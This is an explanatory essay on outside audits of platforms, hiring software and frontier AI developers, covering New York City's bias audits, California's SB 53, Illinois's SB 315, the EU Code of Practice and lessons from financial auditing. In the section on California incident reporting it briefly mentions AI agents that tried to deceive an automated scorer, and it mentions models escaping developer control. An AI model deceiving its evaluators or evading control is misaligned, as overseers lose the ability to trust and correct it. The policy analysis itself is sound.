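The auditors were inconsistent in how they treated matters on which they reached no conclusion. According to KPMG, BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, although none of its separate conclusions was negative. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. Under the delegated regulation, an overall opinion is negative if at least one separate conclusion is negative, so X's result is hard to reconcile with it.

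Albert concludes that the audits have added very little on systemic risk so far. That seems fair for the risk duties but too harsh for the whole system. The same audits revealed that many platforms fail to answer people who report illegal content, which a user could not have established from outside. Auditors with legal rights of access can find such failures when the law states clearly what a company has to do, but they achieve much less when the company also defines success.

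### The impact ratio in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a specific calculation, which avoids vague criteria. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers may use an automated employment decision tool, such as software that ranks job applications, only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in advance that they use the tool.

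The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and of combinations of these, such as Black women. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most successful group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

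Suppose the hospital group from earlier sections uses such a tool to shortlist nurses and computer technicians.

| Job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 60 of 100 (60%) | 84 of 200 (42%) | 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70 |
| Technician | 60 of 300 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.14 ÷ 0.20 = 0.70 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 98 of 300 (32.7%) | 1.00 |

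US federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb that a selection method may be discriminatory if a group's ratio is below 0.8. For each job, the ratio for women is well below that. When the auditor combines the jobs, however, women have the higher selection rate and men have a ratio of 0.92 (0.30 ÷ 0.327), so the tool appears fair to both. The result reverses because most of the women applied for the nursing job, where the tool shortlists a much higher share of applicants of either sex.

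*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of discrimination by hiring software, notes that the city's guidance does not distinguish between ratios for single positions and ratios for all positions combined. In the city's worked example, the auditor appears to merge all the data. A software vendor can also supply past data from several employers for one audit, so a published ratio may reveal little about how applicants are treated at any one employer.

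The required test also leaves out age and disability, and it does not measure whether the tool selects people who can do the job. A tool that chose candidates at random would probably score close to 1.00 for every large group. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the range of groups covered and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells bias audits, so they might gain from broader requirements, but the omissions are plain from the rules.

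The rules define the calculation precisely, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so the hospital group could publish a ratio of 0.30 and still comply, though applicants might sue under other laws against discrimination. Publication is supposed to put pressure on employers, which can work only if they publish.

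### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker would, for an audit of a hiring tool and a notice about its use. The students found audits from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have used it but decided that the law did not apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If the hospital group decided that its recruiters' impressions counted for slightly more than the software's ranking, it would need no audit. An applicant who finds nothing on the website cannot tell this employer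 from one that uses no software or one that is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

The same discretion makes the published audits less informative. Nearly all of those that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. An employer that expects a bad ratio has a good reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law, so the published audits may come mostly from employers that expected good ones. Hiring software in general may be that fair, but these audits are weak evidence of it.

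### The comptroller's review of enforcement

A regulator with the power to question employers could resolve some of this uncertainty. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while DiNapoli's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies.

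"Potential" is an important qualification, because the comptroller's staff were also unsure which tools the law covers. But the department was reviewing the same companies under the same law, so the law's wording cannot easily explain a difference of 17 to 1. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints among the reasons.

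Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law. The department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a statement from the comptroller's office reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants to those employers often don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain. As a result, an employer that ignores the whole law is less likely to attract a complaint than one that publishes a poor audit.

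DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the comptroller made 13 recommendations and the city promised improvements. More active enforcement would help with employers that clearly break the law, but less with those that interpret the definition in their own favour, because the department would have to establish how much weight each recruiter gave to the software.

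The DSA handles this better because the Commission publishes the list of services that need an audit. Anyone could see in December 2025 that the audit reports for Temu and XNXX were missing. If an AI law let Northfield decide for itself whether N-4 was dangerous enough to need an audit, the public could not tell whether a missing report meant that Northfield had broken the law or that no audit was required. Legislators could avoid this by having a regulator keep the list, or by requiring any developer that claims an exemption to publish its reasons.

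## New laws on outside checks of frontier AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law specifically for frontier developers, but only the Illinois law requires an outside audit. All three laws define the companies they cover largely by revenue and computing power, so Northfield has less room to exempt itself than an employer has under New York City's hiring law.

### California's duty to follow a published framework

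The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

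The framework must address ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of models used inside the company, but the developer only has to describe its approach to each. One topic is the use of third parties to assess risks, and a developer could apparently satisfy the law by writing that it rarely uses them.

The developer therefore still sets its own standard on the topics the state chooses, but SB 53 changes the consequences of falling short of it. Suppose Northfield promises to test a model at every doubling of effective compute and skips the third doubling. In 2025, a compliance reviewer who noticed the gap would have recorded a broken promise. Since January 2026, the gap has also been evidence that Northfield broke California law, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The reviewer's check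 is now closer to a compliance audit, by Homewood and colleagues' definition.

Because its promises are legally binding, Northfield has a stronger reason to keep them, but also a reason to have lawyers screen what a reviewer sees, to dispute unclear findings and to promise less next year. The fine is small. Even a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than $1 million a day, so the publicity of a lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent.

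SB 53 also bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban would cover Northfield's published claim about its twelve tests on N-4, and the attorney general would have to judge, as an accountant does, whether any error in it was material.

A developer can still weaken a commitment in its framework before taking an action that would have violated it. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not require advance notice.

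### How California would learn of a breach

SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check compliance regularly. An earlier version would have required a yearly independent audit of whether large developers followed their own safety protocols, with the results going to the attorney general, according to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. The legislature passed SB 53 without that requirement.

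The state instead relies mostly on what developers disclose. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and describe how involved outside evaluators were. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but most categories in the definition require death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's own controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents tried to deceive what they believed was an automated scorer, but lawyers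 could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough.

Employees are another source of information. If staff who work on critical safety risks report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate person inside the company, the developer may not punish them for it. This protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who told METR about a skipped test would have to rely on other laws. The gap matters because OpenAI has already had a dispute with three researchers over what they shared with outsiders.

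*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. So far, the law has done more to give companies this discretion than to set up verification. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

### New York's RAISE Act

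New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles the California and Illinois laws in its definitions, thresholds and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) also finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except for the Illinois audit.

A large developer in New York will therefore have to publish and follow a framework, but it will not have to hire anyone to check that it does. If Northfield skipped a promised test, New York would have about as much trouble finding out as California would.

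### What the Illinois auditor must examine

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It uses the same thresholds as SB 53 for computing power and revenue. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, and from January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A company that first becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

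The auditor has to examine compliance with every duty in one section of the law, which covers more than the framework.

| Duty | What an auditor could check at Northfield |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework on the ten topics | Whether the published text addresses each topic |
| Follow the framework | Whether the promised tests ran, and whether Northfield acted on the results |
| Justify material changes within 30 days | Whether each new version has a published explanation, and when it appeared |
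| Publish a report with each new model | Whether the summaries match the underlying assessments |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Whether Northfield sent them on time and left out anything important |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance | Whether Northfield's public claims match its records |

The audit would mainly check compliance. Northfield's framework must explain how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before releasing a model. The auditor would confirm that this review took place, but would not have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

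The law also requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has named senior staff to carry out the framework and given them enough power to do it. If Northfield's head of safety could object to a release but had no power to delay it, the auditor could describe that weakness even if Northfield had kept every published promise.

Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California does. This requirement is in a different section of the law, and the auditor doesn't have to check whether Northfield met the deadline. The auditor would examine only the framework's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents.

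*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other states' laws. Its value will depend heavily on how auditors interpret their task. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that American accountants use for audits of financial statements, but no comparable standards exist for AI safety frameworks. Auditors must also state whether the developer has "substantially complied". The law does not specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance, so two auditors could reach the same conclusion after doing very different amounts of work. Each report must explain the auditor's method and the kinds of information examined, which gives readers some protection.

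### Independence and access in Illinois

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. Unlike EU rules, it also doesn't limit the other services an auditor can sell the developer before and after an audit, or bar an auditor from auditing the same company for more than ten years. A developer could therefore keep a sympathetic auditor indefinitely, or replace a critical one after a year.

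The auditor needs proven competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that works with an evaluation firm could probably meet this requirement. Illinois doesn't license auditors or keep a register of them.

Lawmakers and business groups have disagreed about whether enough suitable firms exist. The Illinois bill's sponsor, Representative Didech, described a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms and large accounting firms, according to the radio outlet Rewind 93.5. In a letter about a California bill, the state's Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". The groups opposed that bill, but they were right that there is a shortage of accepted standards. Didech's claim is more plausible for accounting work than for judging whether a dangerous-capability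 test followed the promised method.

The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but a strict ban on notes would make it hard to keep the records that other professionals need to check an audit. Unlike the EU's rules for platform auditors, the law gives no explicit right to interview staff or use the developer's systems. An auditor could argue that "materials" include test logs, but might still need the developer's cooperation to have an engineer explain a gap in them.

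### What Illinois publishes and punishes

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws, but must normally describe and justify what it removed.

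State officials can ask for access to the report, but the law grants it "with redactions". They may therefore see no more than the public does unless they obtain the full version some other way, such as in a lawsuit. If Northfield redacted the auditor's account of a failed safeguard, officials might know that something was missing but be unable to judge whether Northfield had a good reason to remove it.

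The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to get an audit and failing to follow the framework. Private citizens cannot sue under this law. If the auditor reports that Northfield skipped the third set of tests, the finding gives the attorney general a documented case, though it does not trigger an automatic fine. Northfield therefore has a strong interest in persuading the auditor that the gap was not material, or that the company complied "substantially" despite it.

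Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed a yearly disclosure statement. If a company on the list has published no audit report, outsiders can ask why. Companies that wrongly failed to file won't be on the list, and outsiders often don't know how much computing power a private model used. Even so, the public will know more than job applicants do under New York City's hiring law. Because the Illinois law sets no deadline for completing the audit, the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

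### California's registered auditors and voluntary verifiers

California has started with who should be allowed to call themselves an AI auditor, a question that Illinois left open. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 deals with "independent verification organisations", auditors the state designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks.

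Designation and registration may help developers identify credible auditors and make it harder for auditors with conflicts of interest to pass as independent, but neither is a finding that any model is safe.

By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must develop the application process for verification organisations, the criteria for designating them and the procedures for suspending them. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets applicants propose their own tests, metrics and methods. Verification organisations can charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and they must remain free of the company's control. The agency can act against an organisation that misrepresents its work, has a conflict of interest or fails to keep adequate records.

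Each verifier must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. It does not have to publish the results of its assessments, so the state could learn a lot about how a verifier works without learning which developers it found unsafe.

No developer has to hire one of these organisations. If somebody sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, an audit against a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if a hospital sued Northfield after N-4 gave dangerous advice, Northfield could use such an audit as evidence that it had been careful, and the hospital could reply that the auditor had never tested medical advice. It is not entirely clear which audits would qualify, because the final law requires the agency to publish criteria for verifiers but no longer gives it a clear duty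 to write safety standards for AI.

The first version of the law would have made certification a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. A later draft created a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Lawmakers removed both provisions. They also dropped a seven-member commission that would have set a minimum compliance standard and a more demanding safety standard. The Chamber of Commerce had objected that seven people could not have enough expertise for every use of AI. The final law instead relies on working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

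The weaker law is easier to defend because a leniently granted certificate can no longer protect a developer from an injured person's claim. It also gives developers much less reason to volunteer for certification. Those that expect to do well are probably the most likely to volunteer, as with New York City's hiring audits.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union relies more on outside tests of models than on outside audits of companies. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they are meeting those duties. Most leading American developers signed its chapter on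 safety and security, but Meta declined.

Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. A developer does not need external evaluators if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the required assessment. It can also proceed without them if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

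The exception for similar models saves effort when a company makes a minor update. But Northfield might decide that N-5 is no more dangerous than N-4 partly because its own tests produced similar scores. If those tests missed a new ability, Northfield would skip the outside evaluation most likely to find it. The shortage of evaluators is a more practical reason for an exception, though Northfield would have less incentive to fund new evaluators if it could release models without outside evaluation.

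Under the Code, developers should also assess their adherence to their own framework and the framework's adequacy at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think that either has been seriously undermined. This combines what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review and an adequacy review, but the developer carries out both. The developer's report goes to the European Commission's AI Office and must cover any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them.

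This remains a first-party check, even though a regulator reads the result. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, which gives a developer some reason to be honest. It can also fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

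### Federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed private verifier twice a year. A federal centre would license the verifiers, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and suspend those that broke the rules.

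The verifier would check compliance with the law and judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. It would have access to unredacted materials, records and staff. The federal centre would receive the results and could refer problems to the US attorney general. As written, the draft would fill several gaps in the Illinois law. Illinois allows developers to follow a designated federal law instead of its own, provided that the federal law requires independent audits that are at least as demanding.

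Anthropic has also changed its position on compulsory checks. In 2024 it supported outside testing but wanted government, industry and researchers to experiment before setting the rules. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that regulators should treat frontier models like airplanes and block those that fail safety standards. The company proposed that independent evaluators publish reviews of developers' risk reports, assessing whether the reasoning was sound and the redactions appropriate. This would subject its rivals to external review similar to what Anthropic has adopted for itself, reducing the competitive disadvantage of its own policy.

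The table compares the laws and proposals by who does the checking and what happens as a result.

| Law or proposal | Who checks | Criteria | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No required outside examiner | The developer's framework and the law's disclosure duties | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | No required outside auditor | The developer's framework and the law's disclosure duties | Binding from January 2027 |
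| SB 315, Illinois | An independent auditor whom the developer chooses and pays | The framework and related legal duties | Compulsory from 2028; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Designated verifiers and registered auditors | Verifiers' proposed methods; state law, if the audit is about compliance | Voluntary under SB 813; some audits count as evidence in lawsuits |
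| EU Code of Practice | External evaluators test models; developers assess their own frameworks | Systemic risk, and the framework's adequacy and the developer's adherence to it | Voluntary route to compliance with the binding AI Act |
| Great American AI Act, draft | A licensed private verifier, twice a year | Legal compliance and the adequacy of safeguards | None unless Congress passes it |

### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

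SB 813 and the federal draft both draw on the idea that governments should license private organisations to check AI. Andrew Freedman's nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, promotes one version. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023.

In Fathom's version, as Scholl summarises it, the government would decide which outcomes count as safe and license verifiers to determine whether developers achieve them. A developer that joined voluntarily and passed would gain partial protection from some lawsuits. A verifier whose clients failed to achieve those outcomes could lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark would also let private regulators impose meaningful penalties on developers, whereas a verifier in Fathom's version can do little more than withdraw certification, and would lose a paying client by doing so.

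Supporters think this would combine public goals with private expertise. A government agency may struggle to hire enough specialists or update its tests every time models improve, whereas competing verifiers would have a reason to invent better tests. Freedman also argues that independent verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political decisions about what to do with them. For example, a verifier could report how often N-4 helps with a cyberattack, and elected officials could decide how much help to allow.

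Scholl doubts that the facts would stay insulated from politics, and points out that vaccines are still a political issue despite strong evidence that they are safe. That objection seems too strong, since evidence can improve a decision even if politicians fight over it. His argument about competition is harder to answer. Developers want verifiers that are quick and cheap, and a verifier that demands more can lose business to one that demands only the legal minimum, as happened with credit-rating agencies. Customers often want stricter checks. The buyer of a building, for example, doesn't want it to burn down. But a company that buys access to an AI model may prefer more features to stricter checks if other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

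The threat of losing a licence would not necessarily prevent this, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a strict verifier's clients together have a 1% chance each year of causing one, and a lenient verifier's clients have a 2% chance. Over ten years, the strict verifier has about a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe, and the lenient one has about an 82% chance. A regulator who judged them only by outcomes would probably see two clean records, even though one verifier had allowed twice the risk.

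Regulators could instead test verifiers directly by giving them systems with known faults, such as a disabled filter or a falsified log, and publishing how many faults each verifier found. This would reveal leniency long before a catastrophe, but only for the kinds of faults the regulator thought to include.

Assigning verifiers to developers at random would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve testing. But if the regulator gave more work to verifiers that found more of the planted faults, verifiers would still have a reason to develop better methods, and they would compete to satisfy the regulator instead of the developers. Neither SB 315 nor the final text of SB 813 requires random assignment, so for now developers in both states can choose who examines them.

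## Financial audits: how they work, and the problem of who pays

Companies on the stock market choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, much as developers in Illinois will choose and pay their safety auditors. Financial auditors have far more developed methods than AI assessors, and a longer history of failures that AI assessors can learn from.

### How an audit of accounts works

Suppose Northfield sells shares to the public and needs an audit of its yearly accounts. It reports revenue of $600 million and a profit before tax of $100 million.

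The auditor starts with criteria that Northfield did not write. In the United States, these are generally accepted accounting principles, a large body of rules that Northfield's competitors also follow. Under these rules, if a customer pays $1.2 million on October 1 for a year's access to N-4, Northfield can count only $300,000 of it as revenue by December 31, because it still owes the customer nine months of service.

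Next, the auditor sets a threshold for *materiality*, the size at which an error could affect an investor's decision. Many auditors begin with about 5% of profit before tax, which is $5 million here. A smaller error can still be material, for instance if it turns a loss into a profit.

The auditor then looks for places where a material error is most likely. Northfield's sales staff earn bonuses on deals they close by the end of the year, so they have a reason to record revenue too early. The cash balance is less of a worry because the bank can confirm it.

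As a control against early or invented sales, Northfield requires a finance manager to approve every contract before the company records any revenue from it. The auditor checks a random sample of contracts for the approvals. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies (the PCAOB), gives an example in which an auditor finds no failures in 60 items and may conclude that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed 5%. If the manager had skipped 5% of a large number of contracts, there would be only about a 4.6% chance ($0.95^{60}$) that a random sample of 60 included none of the skipped ones. Two or more missing approvals in the sample could be too many to support the auditor's conclusion.

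The figures can be wrong even when a control works well, so the auditor also tests individual transactions. The auditor might compare invoices with bank receipts, recalculate the revenue, and ask customers to confirm their contracts. If a random sample covering 10% of revenue contains overstatements of $400,000, a simple projection gives $4 million for the whole year. That is below the $5 million threshold, but close enough that a careful auditor would probably test more contracts.

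Finally, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects, with reasonable assurance.

### The audit risk model

Testing every contract would take too long, and testing too few could miss a material error. PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines *audit risk* as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts. Auditors often divide this risk into three parts:

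$$\text{audit risk} = \text{inherent risk} \times \text{control risk} \times \text{detection risk}$$

*Inherent risk* is how prone an item is to material error, leaving aside the company's controls. *Control risk* is the chance that the controls fail to prevent such an error or catch it in time. *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's tests miss the error.

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% for Northfield's revenue. Because of the sales bonuses, the auditor sets inherent risk at the maximum of 1. The control tests suggest that the manager's approvals would stop about half of all material errors, so control risk is 0.5. The auditor can then work out the highest acceptable detection risk:

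$$\text{detection risk} = \frac{0.05}{1 \times 0.5} = 0.10$$

The remaining tests can therefore have at most a 10% chance of missing a material error. If the approvals had proved worthless, control risk would be 1 and the limit would drop to 5%, so the auditor would need to test more contracts.

The auditor can divide the remaining work between analysis of the overall figures and tests of individual transactions. If comparing revenue with customers' use of N-4 would miss a material error 30% of the time, the transaction tests could miss up to a third of those errors (0.10 ÷ 0.30) and the overall chance of missing one would still be no more than 10%.

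The PCAOB warns that the audit risk model omits some relevant factors, and its inputs are professional judgements. Multiplying the risks can also mislead when somebody is committing fraud. An executive who overrides a control to invent a sale may also forge the contract that the auditor later examines, which makes the auditor's tests more likely to miss the fake sale than the auditor assumed in the calculation.

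The same reasoning works for some claims about AI, such as Northfield's statement that it ran twelve tests on N-4. The control is the software lock that blocks a release while results are missing, and an examiner can search the logs for gaps. The reasoning works much less well for a claim that N-4 is safe, because nobody knows how often a given set of tests misses a dangerous ability. An examiner could estimate detection risk but would struggle to defend the estimate.

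### What an accountant does in a review

Listed American companies also publish quarterly accounts, which their auditors usually review instead of auditing. In a review, the accountant relies mainly on questions to managers and analysis of the figures. If Northfield's revenue rose by 40% in a quarter while customers' use of N-4 rose by 10%, the accountant would ask why and consider whether the answer was plausible. The accountant would not normally test controls, write to customers or compare invoices with bank records. A review is cheaper than an audit but gives only limited assurance.

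An AI compliance reviewer who only interviews managers and reads policies does similar work and should be equally modest about the conclusion. But these reviews can go much further. The most comprehensive package from Homewood and colleagues includes system logs and tests of sampled controls, both of which an accountant would expect in an audit.

Questions and analysis are also less reliable for AI safety than for accounts. Figures in accounts have to agree with one another, so an invented sale leaves a debt that no customer pays. There are fewer records to compare with a safety promise, although a reviewer could check whether Northfield's computing records show enough use for twelve tests. A year-end audit also tests much of what an accountant took on trust when reviewing quarterly accounts, whereas a fuller examination rarely follows an AI compliance review.

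### Enron and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using complex partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Koivula and Tlaie write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents after US regulators began asking questions.

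Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, and the Enron scandal destroyed it. Homewood and colleagues hope that reviewers of AI developers will be strict because they have reputations to protect, but Andersen had a great deal to lose and was still not strict enough with Enron. The staff who dealt with Enron could see the fees every year, while the collapse of the whole firm must have seemed remote.

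Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and auditors of the larger companies to give their own opinion on those controls. Checking controls can reveal a problem before it causes errors in the accounts. If Northfield's approval procedure broke down in a year when its revenue figures happened to be right, the auditor could still report a serious weakness. Illinois's AI law similarly requires auditors to assess a developer's internal controls.

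The Sarbanes-Oxley Act limited the consulting services that auditors can sell to companies they audit, and it made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit that decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them.

However, Congress did not change who pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically. Congress did not adopt the idea.

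### What the PCAOB finds

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others every three years. Its inspectors select individual audits and check whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion at the time. The share of inspected Big Four audits that fell short was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). It rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. For all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

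These rates probably make ordinary audits look worse than they are. Mondaq's *What Directors Should Be Asking About The Audit And The Auditors Now* explains that inspectors pick audits by risk, not at random. A lack of audit evidence also does not necessarily mean that the accounts are materially wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its latest report on Deloitte, where it found 3 of 64 audits deficient. Still, inspectors found that more than a third of the audits they examined in 2024 rested on too little evidence, even though auditors have detailed standards and a regulator that publishes its findings. AI assessors have neither, so their work is unlikely to be more reliable.

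The Big Four did much better in 2025, when their combined rate fell to 8%. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) questions whether the firms improved this much. EY's rate had been 37% two years earlier. If the Big Four had kept improving at their recent pace, their combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The post suggests that the PCAOB's new board, or the SEC, may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed in draft reports, but calls this speculative. The drafts are confidential by law, so outsiders cannot compare them with the published reports.

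The evidence is mixed. Preliminary results already showed an improvement in 2025, before the PCAOB's new chair took office in February 2026, so the change of chair cannot explain all of it. But Canada's audit regulator found significant problems in 23% of the files it inspected in 2025, almost the same as the 24% in 2024 (CPAB, 2026). The Canadian figures cover a different mix of firms, so they are only a rough check.

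The PCAOB is weaker than it was. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026) counts 39 actions against auditors by the SEC and the PCAOB in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. The PCAOB began most of its actions that year before its chair resigned in July.

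The board still inspects auditors, and its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants a permanent inspection programme for auditors of brokerage firms by early 2027. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

This history matters for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI. A government that can replace an oversight board's members and cut its budget can also make the board more lenient. If inspection results then improve, the public may not be able to tell whether the cause is better audits or more lenient inspections.

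### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into complicated securities and paid agencies to rate them. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later lost much of their value.

Research that Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that the complexity of the securities does not alone explain why the agencies' ratings were inaccurate. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency and found that its internal surveillance team judged such securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so the agency had expertise it did not fully use.

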